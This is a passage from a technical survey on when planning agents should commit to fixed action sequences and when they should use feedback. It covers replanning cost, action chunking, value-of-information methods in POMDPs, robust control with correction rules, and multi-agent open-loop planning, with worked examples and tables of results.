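Replanning undervalues information for the same reason. In the system that Maynard-Zhang and colleagues studied, stronger actions produce clearer observations. The best open-loop plan and the certainty-equivalent policy use the same formula for each action, but the plan applies it to a forecast from the start of the task and the policy applies it to the latest estimate of the state. The best open-loop plan from that estimate would start with the same action, so in this system the certainty-equivalent policy is the same as replanning at every step.

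A replanning agent uses every observation it gets, but it never chooses an action in order to get more informative observations, so it can perform far worse than a policy that probes for information.

### Choosing a commitment length

The scalar noise system with a = 1 also shows when to skip some replanning. Suppose the agent observes the state, cancels the current distance, and then commits for k steps. The random pushes accumulate, so the expected cost is 1 after the first step, 2 after the second, and k after the last. The average cost per step is (k + 1)/2.

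If each round of observing and replanning costs c, the total cost per step is

(k + 1)/2 + c/k

This is lowest when k is close to √(2c). With c = 8, the best commitment length is 4 steps.

| Commitment length | Cost from noise, per step | Cost of replanning, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 9 |

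The exact commitment length matters little near the optimum, since committing for 3 or 5 steps is worse by less than 0.2 per step. The best length grows with the square root of the penalty for replanning, so it doubles only when that penalty quadruples.

A more general rule applies to any system in which each further step without looking costs more than the last. The agent should continue while the next step's expected cost is below the average cost per step so far, including replanning. In this example, the first three steps and one replan cost 1 + 2 + 3 + 8 = 14, or 4.67 per step. The fourth step costs 4, which lowers the average to 4.5. A fifth would cost 5 and raise the average, so the agent should look again after the fourth step.

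How long to commit depends on how quickly errors grow. The table keeps the replanning cost at 8 but uses other values of a, the share of the distance that carries over to the next step.

| a | Best commitment length | Total cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never replan | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 3.91 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 5.32 |

With a = 0.5, old disturbances fade so quickly that replanning is not worthwhile at any cost above 0.44.

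Committing for longer can also improve the plans. If the total computing time is fixed, planning every four steps instead of every step gives each search four times as many simulations, which halves the sampling error in its averages.

These calculations assign a single cost to observing and planning together. Often observing is easy and only the search takes much computation, so the agent can keep its plan and correct small deviations with a simple rule. In the noise system, the rule u = −x keeps the cost at 1 per step without any search. *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a general version in which the agent plans as if there were no noise, adds a correction proportional to the deviation from the plan, and replans only when the deviation becomes large. If ε is the size of the noise, the resulting cost is within order ε⁴ of the optimum, so halving the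 noise reduces the gap to about a sixteenth. Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues, in *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control*, obtained the same order for replanning at every step without averaging over the noise. Both results concern small noise and smooth costs, so they do not cover the steering example, where the cost has a sharp point at zero.

### Reusing a search tree

A fixed commitment length ignores how well the current plan is working. *Open Loop Execution of Tree-Search Algorithms* (Lecarpentier, Infantes and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that decides at each step whether to replan. After the agent takes the recommended action, the branch below that action already contains estimates for the next action. The agent can follow those estimates or build a new tree from its current state.

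The action recommended at a node is the best one for the mixture of states merged there, but it may be wrong for the state that the agent has actually reached. Reusing the branch is safe if the same action is best in all the likely states. Lecarpentier and colleagues tried five tests, each of which triggers a new search under a different condition:

- Untried action: the search has not yet tried every action at this node.
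- Wrong cluster: the simulated states fall into separate clusters, and the actual state is not in a main one.
- Spread of states: the simulated states vary too much.
- Distance: the actual state is too far from the simulated ones, relative to their spread.
- Spread of returns: the returns from the recommended action vary too much.

Only the cluster and distance tests use the actual state. An agent can apply the others without observing it, which is useful when observations require a lot of resources.

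The estimates become less reliable further down the tree because fewer simulations reach each node. Lecarpentier and colleagues proved a bound on the chance of choosing the wrong action at a node, but it relies on a guaranteed minimum number of simulations, which shrinks to roughly its logarithm at each level. With 10,000 simulations at the root, and a constant in their formula set to 1, that minimum is only 10 at the next level and 3 at the one after. The recommended branch usually gets far more simulations than that, so the bound is very conservative.

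Each test was compared with replanning at every step on three problems, and the table shows the results. In the simplest problem, the agent starts in the middle of a five-cell track and earns a reward at either end. A move sometimes goes the wrong way, and the agent should then turn towards the nearer end. The second is a continuous maze with three waypoints, and the third is a continuous version of the track.

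| Test | Five-cell track | Maze | Continuous track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untried action | Worst | Worst | Worst |
| Wrong cluster | About equal | – | – |
| Spread of states | About equal | Worse | About equal |
| Distance | About equal | About equal | Worse |
| Spread of returns | About equal | About equal | Worse |

On the five-cell track, the cluster and spread-of-states tests needed much less computation than constant replanning when moves were reliable, but this advantage disappeared as wrong moves became common. The distance and spread-of-returns tests continued to save computation on that track and in the maze. On the continuous track, they reused too many trees when noise was high.

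No test was best everywhere, and Lecarpentier and colleagues had to tune the thresholds for each problem. The tests also don't guarantee that the reused action is still the best one, although other methods can prove this in some cases.

### Learning the value of action chunks

Agents that learn from recorded experience can also choose a short sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk. Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, argue that the number of actions an agent evaluates together can differ from the number it carries out before looking again.

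Evaluating chunks of actions can speed up learning. Many agents learn a critic, a function that estimates the return that follows an action. After each recorded step, the training method moves this estimate towards the reward received plus the critic's estimate for the next step. Information about a distant reward therefore travels back one step at a time, and errors build up. With chunks of 25 actions, the method adds up 25 recorded rewards before it uses the next estimate. For a task with 3,000 steps, this shortens the chain of estimates from 3,000 to 120.

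A critic for single actions could also add up 25 recorded rewards. But if a good action was followed by bad ones in the data, the critic would underestimate the good action. A chunk critic avoids this because it evaluates the whole sequence.

However, the critic can make a different mistake if the data came from an agent that reacted to what it saw. Suppose the data come from the best policy in the nine-state problem, along with some trials of the safe branch. That policy goes up twice only when the first move leads to s₂, so every recorded "up, then up" earns 30. The critic therefore values this chunk at 30, but an agent that commits to it earns 15 on average, less than the 20 it would have earned on the safe branch.

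Li and colleagues measure this problem with a condition called open-loop consistency. Data are consistent to within ε if replaying the recorded actions without looking would change the probability of any event involving the states by at most ε. In the example, the state after the first move is always s₂ in the recordings of "up, then up", but only half the time in a blind replay, so ε is at least 0.5.

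The weak form of the condition compares distributions averaged over all recorded sequences. This is enough to estimate the average value of the recorded behaviour, but not to choose the best chunk, because a rare lucky sequence can still look excellent. The strong form requires consistency for every recorded sequence. If it holds for the data and for the behaviour of an optimal policy, and the data include that policy's sequences, the learned chunks lose at most

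3ε × 1/(1 − γ) × 1/(1 − γʰ)

compared with the best closed-loop policy. Here h is the chunk length, and each reward is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, h = 25 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 13.5, out of a highest possible return of 100. The bound holds even if most of the recorded behaviour is poor.

### Running only part of a chunk

An agent can choose a whole chunk, carry out only its first action, and then look again. In the nine-state problem, this makes the critic's mistake useful. The critic values "up, then up" at 30, so the agent goes up, sees the new state, picks the right second action and earns 30. The returns in recordings of a reacting agent reflect the benefit of feedback, which a search over fixed sequences would miss.

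Li and colleagues prove that running only the first action of each chunk is near-optimal under two conditions. They treat the data as a mixture of sources, one of which is an optimal policy. A trial's outcome here means the rewards during the chunk plus the best return available afterwards. First, within each source, trials that start with the same action in the same state must have similar outcomes. Second, across all the sources combined, trials with the same whole chunk must have similar outcomes. Both conditions hold in the nine-state example, where every recorded trial that starts with up earns 30 and every trial that starts with down earns 20.

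The first condition can fail because of luck. Suppose going up reveals a button 1% of the time, and pressing it earns 100. If one source presses the button whenever it appears and otherwise earns nothing, every recorded "up, then press" sequence earns 100. An agent that trusts this value goes up but rarely finds a button, so it earns 1 on average instead of the 20 it could have earned safely. Looking after the first action does not help, because the agent has already made the mistake of going up.

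Decoupled Q-chunking, a method Li and colleagues built on this analysis, trains one critic on long chunks. A second critic learns the best value a shorter chunk could have if the agent continued it well. The agent generates several short chunks that resemble the recorded behaviour, carries out the one with the highest value, and then looks again, so it never has to produce a full 25-action chunk.

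The experiments tested the method on six difficult tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for learning from recorded data. The tasks involve moving cubes, solving puzzles with a robot arm, and walking a simulated humanoid through a maze. The table gives average scores over ten training runs.

| Task | One-step critic | Many-step rewards, single-action critic | Full chunks | Part of each full chunk | Decoupled Q-chunking |
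|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 47 | 93 | 20 | 27 | 98 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 27 | 35 | 40 | 92 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 34 |
| Humanoid maze | 0 | 95 | 48 | 80 | 92 |
| 4 × 5 puzzle | 19 | 93 | 20 | 33 | 96 |
| 4 × 6 puzzle | 19 | 91 | 28 | 33 | 83 |

Comparing the two full-chunk columns comes closest to isolating the effect of looking sooner, because both use a policy that produces full chunks. Running only part of each chunk raised the average score on all six tasks, most clearly in the maze, but the confidence intervals overlap on three. Decoupled Q-chunking did much better than either on most tasks, but it also makes the policy easier to learn, so its improvement doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone.

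The simpler method, which sums many rewards and uses a single-action critic, scored higher on the larger puzzle and slightly higher in the maze, so long chunks are not always necessary for fast learning. Li and colleagues use the same chunk length in every state and suggest that future methods could vary it.

### Keeping the forecast but watching the state

An agent that has to rely on one forecast for several steps may still be able to choose its actions one at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive a forecast at the start of each block of K steps. A fixed-block agent chooses all K actions at once, while a block-feedback agent uses the same forecast but sees the state before choosing each action.

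Lu and colleagues proved that the optimal block-feedback policy never does worse than the optimal fixed-block policy, because it can always choose the same actions. Suppose feedback adds at most g to the value of one block of K steps, when both agents are evaluated using the optimal block-feedback policy's values for the future after the block. The total advantage of feedback is then at most g/(1 − γᴷ). With blocks of four steps and γ = 0.95, a gain of at most 1 per block adds up to at most 5.4 in total. An analyst can therefore bound the value of feedback over an endless task by studying a single block.

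When the states can be listed, dynamic programming can also plan a block with feedback faster than a fixed block. In Lu and colleagues' tests on a simulated battery at a wind farm, planning five-step blocks took 0.23 seconds with feedback and 0.61 seconds with fixed actions.

The battery model used electricity prices and wind data from California. With slightly noisy three-step forecasts, block feedback reduced costs by 12.9% compared with a policy that saw the state but had no forecast. Updating the forecast at every step increased the saving to 16.2%. The fixed-block policy was never cheaper than block feedback, and the two cost the same when the forecasts were perfect. In a separate factory simulation, committing to fixed blocks without any forecast did worse than observing the state at every step. If forecasts or searches take a lot of resources but observations take few, the agent can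 update its forecast occasionally and still respond to every state.

### Plans written by language models

Language-model agents can write a whole plan before acting or choose one action at a time. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) defines open-loop planning as choosing the most probable action sequence from the initial state, and closed-loop planning as choosing each action from all the states seen so far. In LLM+P, one of the systems it describes, a language model translates the task into a formal language and a conventional planner produces the complete plan. Another, LLM-DP, also monitors the world and adapts to changes. Acting one step at a time requires more model calls and usually a longer history in each. If every step adds 500 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, an agent that rereads its full history processes 105,000 tokens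 over 20 steps. A plan written in advance can reduce this processing while still using some feedback, because it can include instructions such as "if the flight is full, book the train". Such a plan is a closed-loop policy even though the model wrote it all at once. An agent that chooses the most probable next action can react to surprises, but it may still cancel the train before checking the flight.

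## Adding feedback only where it changes the decision

A travel plan that includes "if the flight is full, book the train" depends on one observation and fixes everything else in advance. Tree search can similarly branch on outcomes only where they could change the next action, and merge them elsewhere. It is hard to find where branching matters without first searching the whole closed-loop tree.

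### Comparing bounds on each action

*Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) proposes a search that starts open-loop and adds feedback until it can identify the best first action. The search can switch each node in its tree between open-loop mode, which merges observations, and closed-loop mode, which branches on them.

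The planner calculates two values for every first action:

- Lower bound: at each open-loop node, the agent ignores the observation. The best closed-loop policy could ignore it too, so its value is at least this high.
- Upper bound: at each of those nodes, the agent sees the true state. This is more information than any real observation provides, so the best policy cannot do better.

Unlike a hindsight bound, the upper bound doesn't assume the agent knows future random events. Neither calculation requires going through each observation at the simplified nodes, so the amount of computation there no longer grows with the number of observations.

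If one action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, that action is the best. Otherwise, the planner switches some nodes to closed-loop mode and recalculates the bounds, reusing its results for unchanged nodes. A switch can only tighten the bounds. Once every node is closed-loop, both bounds equal the exact value.

Suppose a robot is choosing among three routes, with these invented bounds:

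| Nodes that branch on observations | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 9 | 5 to 8 | 1 to 4.5 |
| One after A | 6.5 to 8.5 | 5 to 8 | 1 to 4.5 |
| Two after A, one after B | 7 to 8 | 5.5 to 6.8 | 1 to 4.5 |

With no branching, the lower bounds are the ordinary open-loop values, so an open-loop planner would take B. Route C is already ruled out because it is worth at most 4.5 and B is worth at least 5. In the last row, A is worth at least 7 and B at most 6.8, so the planner takes A without finding the exact value of either route or ever branching on an observation after C.

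In the nine-state problem, the first bounds are 15 to 30 for going up and exactly 20 for going down. Switching the node after "up" to closed-loop planning raises the lower bound for going up to 30, which settles the choice. The method saves the least computation when two actions are almost equally good, because the planner may have to build most of the closed-loop tree to tell which is better, even though choosing the wrong one would hardly matter.

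### How well the bounds work

For large problems, the planner has to estimate the bounds by simulation, so the guarantee holds only with some probability and requires many samples. With four actions, three steps and rewards between −1 and 1, Kong and Indelman's formula requires about 77,000 samples at each node to put the estimates for the first action within 0.3 of the true bounds with 95% probability. A practical planner uses far fewer and relies on the estimates being good enough.

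Kong and Indelman tested two versions on a 20 × 20 grid, where a robot has to reach a goal and avoid obstacles. The robot is unsure of its position, and a beacon provides noisy location readings. The first version adds the switches to SparsePFT, a planner based on sparse sampling, and the second adds them to POMCP.

| Planner | Average return | Computing time | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparsePFT | 12.64 | 345.9 s | 100 |
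| SparsePFT with switches | 12.50 | 20.66 s | 100 |
| POMCP | 7.456 | 2.5 s | 20 |
| POMCP with switches | 7.533 | 0.05 s | 20 |

The first comparison shows a 16.7-fold speedup with nearly the same return. But returns varied so much between trials that the results are also consistent with a loss of about 1.7, or 14%.

The 50-fold speedup in the second comparison is partly due to how slowly POMCP improves on this task. Increasing its time from 0.05 to 2.5 seconds raised its return only from 6.988 to 7.456. With equal time, the switches raised returns by 7% to 10%. This version switches nodes at random as the search continues, and it is guaranteed to find the optimal value only as the number of simulations approaches infinity.

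These are small navigation tasks. Kong and Indelman did not include a purely open-loop planner, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing where to branch and how much from branching less.

### Skipping a search safely

Similar bounds can show that the same next action will be best whatever the agent observes, so the agent can skip the next search. Kong and Indelman's planner checks this while the agent is carrying out its current action.

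The check relies on a limit on how much one observation can change the belief. Let C be the smallest nonzero probability of any reading in any reachable state, divided by the largest. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of each state by a factor between C and 1/C. If all values are positive, the planner can multiply its forecast lower bounds by C and divide its upper bounds by C so that they hold for every possible reading. An action is safe to fix in advance if its forecast lower bound is at least 1/C² times every other action's upper bound.

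With C = 0.9, the best action has to be worth 23% more than any other. If a sensor reports the correct cell 90% of the time and each of four neighbouring cells 2.5% of the time, C is 1/36, and the best action has to be worth 1,296 times as much as any other. Over several steps, the values of C multiply, so the test becomes even stricter. Adding a constant to every reward can make all the values positive, but it also shrinks the best action's relative lead.

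The planner can loosen the test by considering only the most likely readings and replanning if any other arrives. In a tunnel navigation task, Kong and Indelman considered the four most likely readings. The agent skipped replanning in 24% of steps and earned an average return of 231.3 over 100 trials, compared with 235.7 when it always replanned. They attribute the difference to chance but do not report how much the returns varied. The checks increased total computing time from 91 to 221 seconds, but most of this work took place while the agent was moving, so total elapsed time fell from 240.6 to 230.7 seconds.

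The proof also has a gap, because C leaves out probabilities of zero. A reading that rules out a state changes the belief by more than C allows. In the nine-state problem, the agent always sees the correct state, so the only nonzero probability is 1 and C is 1. After going up, both second actions have a forecast value of 15, so the test would allow the agent to commit to either one without looking, although the wrong one earns nothing. The guarantee holds if every allowed reading is possible in every state the agent could have reached.

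### Measuring what an observation is worth

Another approach accepts a small loss in return for a simpler plan. In *Belief-Dependent Macro-Action Discovery in POMDPs using the Value of Information*, Flaspohler, Roy and Fisher calculate two values for each belief in a stored set, one assuming that the agent uses the next observation and one assuming that the agent ignores it. If the two values differ by at most a threshold τ, the planner marks the belief as open-loop.

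It then joins open-loop actions into macro-actions, fixed sequences that the agent carries out as a unit. Without observations, each action leads from one belief to exactly one other, so the planner follows this chain until it reaches a belief where observing is worth more than τ. The agent therefore observes more often in some situations than in others. The planner also has far fewer beliefs to evaluate, because the open-loop steps do not branch.

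Flaspohler and colleagues describe three situations where an observation is worth little, using a robot that tracks a plankton bloom:

- The bloom is drifting in a steady current, so its movement is predictable.
- It is far from any beach, so its exact position doesn't matter.
- The sensors are too noisy in that area to reveal much.

If the stored beliefs cover the reachable ones closely, the total loss is at most about τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and τ = 0.1, this bound is about 2. A sparser set adds error because the agent uses the macro-action stored for the nearest belief. The planner must also calculate both values for every stored belief before the agent starts.

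In one test, an agent tracked a target that moved predictably along the edges of a 10 × 10 grid and randomly in the middle. Over 500 trials, the macro-action planner earned an average of 3,039.5, compared with 2,800.2 for a closed-loop planner and 2,584.3 for one that took an observation every 15 steps. An exact closed-loop planner would have done at least as well as the macro-action planner, but this one had to approximate values over a much larger set of beliefs. When the target moved randomly everywhere, the macro-action and closed-loop planners performed about equally well.

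Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, build a similar test into Monte Carlo tree search. Each action has two copies, one followed by the usual observation and the other by a blank one. The search reduces the estimated value of the first copy by a fraction κ, so it favours branching only if the observation adds more value than this reduction removes. With four actions and 100 observations, the extra copies raise the maximum number of branches per step from 400 to 404, and the search can avoid most of these branches.

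The guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, the highest possible return is 20, and setting κ to 1% allows a loss of up to 4 over a long horizon.

Laouar and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three tasks, including a game of tag with about 1.5 million possible observations, and their planner had the highest average return on every task. A purely open-loop version also beat an ordinary closed-loop tree search on one task, where a robot collects rocks of uncertain quality. But if their planner underestimates an observation's value early on, the penalty can keep it from exploring that branch. Reducing κ as the number of simulations grows removes this bias in the limit.

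### Exploring likely outcomes first

If the state is visible and each action has only a few possible outcomes, the planner can keep every outcome and decide which ones to explore further. Buşoniu, Munos and colleagues (2011), in *Optimistic Planning for Sparsely Stochastic Systems*, assume that the planner knows the probability of each outcome, which is more than a generative model provides. Their algorithm works like this:

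1. Expand a state by adding every possible outcome of every action.
2. Calculate an upper bound on each action's value by assuming that all rewards beyond the tree will be 1, the highest possible.
3. Starting from the root, follow the action with the highest upper bound at each state, and include all of its outcomes.
4. Among the unexpanded states this reaches, expand the one with the largest probability × γ^depth.
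5. When the budget runs out, assume that all rewards beyond the tree will be 0, and carry out the action with the highest value.

Expanding the state can lower the upper bound at the root by at most the quantity in step 4. Suppose each action has a 60% outcome and a 40% outcome, and γ is 0.95. A state reached by three likely outcomes scores 0.185, and one reached by two unlikely outcomes scores 0.144. The planner therefore looks a fourth step ahead on the likely path before it looks a third step ahead on the unlikely one.

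Buşoniu and colleagues compared this method with OLOP on a pendulum that must swing back and forth to build enough energy to stand upright. The motor sometimes delivered only 70% of the chosen voltage. With budgets of up to 1,000 expansions, and a matching number of simulated transitions for OLOP, their planner had much lower regret than OLOP, which did about as poorly as uniform planning because it had too few samples to tighten its bounds.

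In a simulated HIV infection, the planner chose every five days whether to give each of two drugs, whose effectiveness varied at random. It eventually stopped both drugs, and the simulated immune system kept the infection under control. Each decision took about 350 seconds.

This planner keeps all the feedback within its tree, and its bounds always contain the true value of each action. The 2011 paper does not prove how quickly the regret falls. The computation needed to expand a state grows with the number of outcomes, so the method doesn't suit problems like 2048, where a single move can have many.

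### A planned path with a correction rule

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor forces, the planner can choose one path and add a rule for correcting deviations. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the usual form:

action = planned action + K × (actual state − planned state)

The "tube" is the region around the planned path that the actual state cannot leave, provided that disturbances stay within a known limit.

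Suppose a robot has to stay within 5 metres of the centre of a corridor, and each step can push it up to 1 metre sideways. With a fixed sequence of actions, the pushes could total 6 metres after six steps, so no sequence is safe for that long. With K = −1, the robot cancels each push on the next step and is never more than 1 metre from its planned path, so the planner only has to keep that path within 4 metres of the centre. If the robot can steer by at most 3 metres per step, the plan can use 2 metres, leaving 1 for corrections.

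The planner usually fixes K in advance, which requires little computation but may make the plan too cautious. *Relationships Between Affine Feedback Policies for Robust Control with Constraints* (Goulart and Kerrigan, 2005) studies a more flexible rule, in which each action is a planned value plus a weighted sum of all past disturbances. The agent can calculate each disturbance by comparing the state it predicted with the state it reached. Setting all the weights to zero gives an open-loop plan, and a fixed K is another special case.

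Goulart and Kerrigan prove that, for linear systems, this rule can produce exactly the same behaviour as one that multiplies past states and adds a constant. But its settings are much easier to optimise. In their example, x′ = x + u + w, each disturbance w is at most 1 in size and each action u at most 3. The system starts at 0 with no planned actions, the second action is L₁ times the current state, and the third is L₂ times the current state. The settings L₁ = −1, L₂ = 3 and L₁ = 1, L₂ = 1 both respect the action limit, but their average, L₁ = 0, L₂ = 2, can require an action of size 4. If the planner chooses multiples of the disturbances instead, the average of two rules that respect the limit always respects it too. The problem is then convex, so standard solvers can find the best rule.

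For a 20-step plan, the flexible rule has 190 matrices of multiples to set, instead of one K. According to *Efficient Robust Optimization for Robust Control with Constraints*, the time for each iteration of a standard solver can grow with the sixth power of the horizon if it doesn't exploit the problem's structure. Doubling the horizon would then make each iteration take 64 times as long.

Newer solvers are fast enough for moving robots. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2025) optimises the path, the correction rule and a bound on the model's error together. In a simulated rocket landing, each update took an average of 19.7 milliseconds. If the first planning problem has a solution and disturbances stay within their assumed limits, the method guarantees that the rocket stays within its constraints, every later planning problem has a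 solution, and the system remains stable. *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (2026) extends this kind of planning to larger systems by running it on a graphics processor. The solver it builds on alternates between improving the path and the correction rule.

Leeman and colleagues' controller carries out only the first action before planning again, so it never uses most of the correction rule it calculates. But the rule lets the planner account for later corrections when it checks whether a path is safe. Replanning over fixed sequences of actions would rule out many paths that are safe only because the agent can correct its course.

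However, these rules adjust one path, so they cannot represent a choice such as "go left if the right side is blocked". They also assume that the agent can measure the state, so they give it no reason to seek information.

### Signs that an open-loop planner needs feedback

The clearest sign is that the planner avoids options that are good only if the agent can choose again later, such as going up in the nine-state problem. Another is that it never pays for information. In the problem with a prize of 100 behind one of two doors, guessing is worth 50. A search over fixed sequences assigns a value of 40 to paying 10 for a hint and then opening the left door, because the sequence opens that door whatever the hint reveals. The planner therefore never buys the hint.

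Rewarding the planner for gathering information is not enough to fix this. In Nuijten and de Vries's maze test, one open-loop planner with such a reward visited the cue in all 100 episodes but achieved the best outcome in only one, and another achieved it in 12. Two closed-loop planners with the same kind of reward achieved it in 95 and 98 episodes.

Closed-loop planning can also fail if it assumes the agent will have information it hasn't gathered. Two other planners in the same test never visited the cue. They could make later actions depend on the goal's location whether or not the agent had looked, so visiting the cue seemed to add nothing.

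A simple simulation can detect both signs by forcing each possible first action in turn, letting the planner replan normally afterwards, and comparing the average returns. If a rejected action does better than the planner's usual choice, the step after that action is a good place to start branching. In the example with the doors, forcing the agent to buy the hint raises its return from 50 to 90. The test can miss options that require two unattractive steps, such as fetching a key card before reaching the hint, because the planner may turn back after the first. Forcing pairs of actions can find these options, but it increases the number of cases to simulate from A to A².

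## Planning for many cooperating agents

Forcing every possible first action is a practical test for one robot with five actions, but n agents with d actions each have dⁿ joint actions. Ten such robots have nearly ten million, so simulating each joint action even once would take more computation than is usually available.

The methods below are for agents that share one reward. Some assume every agent can see the full state, while others allow agents to see only part of it. Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis point out in *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents* that finding an optimal plan for the team is NEXP-complete when agents have partial views.

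### Joint actions and joint outcomes

Feedback adds a second kind of growth. If each of the ten robots can succeed or fail at its move, every joint action has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, and a closed-loop policy needs a response to each one. Over five steps, the policy has to cover about 1.1 × 10¹² situations.

| What the planner searches | Size for ten robots and five steps |
|---|---|
| Closed-loop tree | (5¹⁰ × 2¹⁰)⁵ = 10⁵⁰ leaves |
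| Open-loop plans for the whole team | 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴ plans |
| Open-loop plans for each robot separately | 10 × 5⁵ = 31,250 plans |

Open-loop search removes the growth from joint outcomes, a factor of about 10¹⁵ here, but not the growth from joint actions. The planner can reduce the growth from joint actions by factoring the plan by agent, which means searching for each agent's actions separately instead of treating every combination as a different option.

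Sampling outcomes doesn't make the closed-loop tree much easier to search. Suppose each agent's action is equally likely to succeed or fail, and the planner tries a single joint action in 512 simulations. Those simulations reach about 400 different states, most of them only once, so the planner learns very little about what to do next in any of them.

In some problems, the planner can reduce the number of joint actions by ignoring which agent does what. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of fighting wildfires, where the result depends only on how many firefighters of each type go to each fire. Its largest simulations had 50 agents and 1.27 × 10³⁰ joint actions, which is what four actions per agent would give. But there are only 23,426 ways to divide 50 identical agents among four actions.

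Their planner chooses actions for one agent that cannot communicate with the others. To save more computation, it predicts the behaviour of a sample of the agent's neighbours and extrapolates to the rest. With 50 neighbours, a sample of 34 is enough to estimate the share taking each action to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The planner uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search that still branches on what the agent observes, so its plans are closed-loop. Counting how many neighbours take each action works only if agents of the same type are interchangeable.

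### Giving each agent its own search

If agents carry different items or have different tasks, the planner has to keep track of who does what. Distributed online open-loop planning (DOOLP), which Belzner and Gabor propose in *Scalable Multiagent Coordination with Distributed Online Open Loop Planning*, gives each agent its own search. In the version they recommend, called DOTS, every agent has a stack of Thompson-sampling bandits, one for each time step. All the agents then do the following in parallel:

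1. Observe the current state.
2. Sample a plan from their own bandits.
3. Ask the other agents for plans sampled from their bandits.
4. Simulate all these plans together and record the team's reward at each step.
5. Add up the rewards from each step onwards, and use the totals to update their own bandits only.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the simulation budget runs out, then carry out the first action of their best plan and start again.

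The sampled plans also show how certain each agent is. An agent that has not settled on a plan sends a different one each time, so its teammates learn which actions work well on average across those plans. Once it settles, it keeps sending nearly the same plan, and its teammates can adapt to it.

Every agent's plan keeps changing, so old returns soon become misleading. In the tests, each bandit kept only the last ten returns for each action, which keeps the estimates up to date but makes them noisier. If each of seven teammates adds noise with variance 1 to the team's return while it explores, the difference between two averages of ten returns has a standard error of about 1.2. An agent therefore cannot reliably detect a difference of 1 until its teammates start exploring less.

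The method also needs a lot of communication. With eight agents and 512 simulations each, the agents exchange 8 × 7 × 512 = 28,672 sampled plans before every action. They could communicate less often. *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* (2020) mentions a tree search by Best and colleagues in which agents send each other their open-loop plans only periodically. Open-loop plans are easy to send because a five-step plan for one robot contains only five actions.

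### Eight items in a factory

Belzner and Gabor tested DOTS in a simulated factory. Each item needs certain kinds of processing in a certain order, and an agent chooses which machine the item queues for next. Each machine handles one item at a time and sometimes fails. The team earns reward for completed processing, minus the cost of using each machine.

With eight items and four machines, each agent can choose a machine or wait, so it has five choices at each step. Over four steps, there are 5³² joint plans, or about 2.3 × 10²². The paper's general formula has the wrong exponent, but its total of "more than 10²²" is correct. Each agent has only 5⁴ = 625 individual plans, and the eight bandit stacks together store 8 × 4 × 5 = 160 sets of action statistics.

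Almost all of this reduction comes from factoring the plan rather than from giving up feedback. If machine failures are the only source of chance, the four machines have at most 2⁴ = 16 joint outcomes per step, or 65,536 over four steps. Ignoring these outcomes reduces a closed-loop tree with about 10²⁷ leaves to 10²² open-loop plans, and factoring then reduces those to eight searches over 625 plans each.

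Belzner and Gabor compared DOTS with three other methods, using 64, 128, 256 or 512 simulations per action and 50 runs of each. Two were versions of DOOLP with different bandit rules. One used UCB, and the other used ε-greedy, which chose the action with the best average 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. The third was random search, which simulates random joint plans and keeps the one with the best result.

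DOTS had the highest average score at every budget, although ε-greedy matched it at 512 simulations. UCB did worse than both, and random search did much worse than all three versions of DOOLP. Belzner and Gabor set UCB's exploration constant to 1, which may have lowered its scores if returns were much larger than 1.

None of the methods was a closed-loop planner, so the experiment doesn't show whether planning without feedback helped or hurt. The comparison with random search also doesn't isolate the benefit of coordination, because random search never learns from its simulations which actions tend to work.

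In a second test, the agents left some of their teammates out of each simulation, as if messages had been lost. At 512 simulations, DOTS performed about as well with 75% of teammates missing as with none. One likely reason is that the missing teammates changed from one simulation to the next, so each agent still received about 128 plans from every teammate before acting. With fewer simulations, DOTS was slightly sensitive to the losses but still did better than the other versions of DOOLP.

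UCB did better when messages were lost. Belzner and Gabor suggest that its optimism early in the search leads teams to settle on poor combinations, and that less communication may reduce this effect.

### When separate plans don't fit together

Factoring can fail when the value of one agent's action depends on what another agent does. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each can keep to its left or its right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass each other and earn 10. Otherwise they block each other and earn nothing.

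If its teammate chooses at random, a robot averages 5 whether it goes left or right. Robots that plan without communicating therefore each settle on a side by luck, and they block each other half the time. Exchanging samples usually solves this. If one robot happens to choose left 60% of the time, the other averages 6 by going left and 4 by going right. The second robot starts to favour left, which makes left better for the first robot too. But the robots may run out of simulations before they agree, or they may both switch sides at once and still block each other.

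*Leveraging Statistical Multi-Agent Online Planning with Emergent Value Function Approximation* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2018) says that agents planning separately need an explicit way to coordinate. They could exchange plans, predict each other's actions, or use the same random seed so they all generate the same samples. In the corridor, a fixed rule such as "keep left" would also work.

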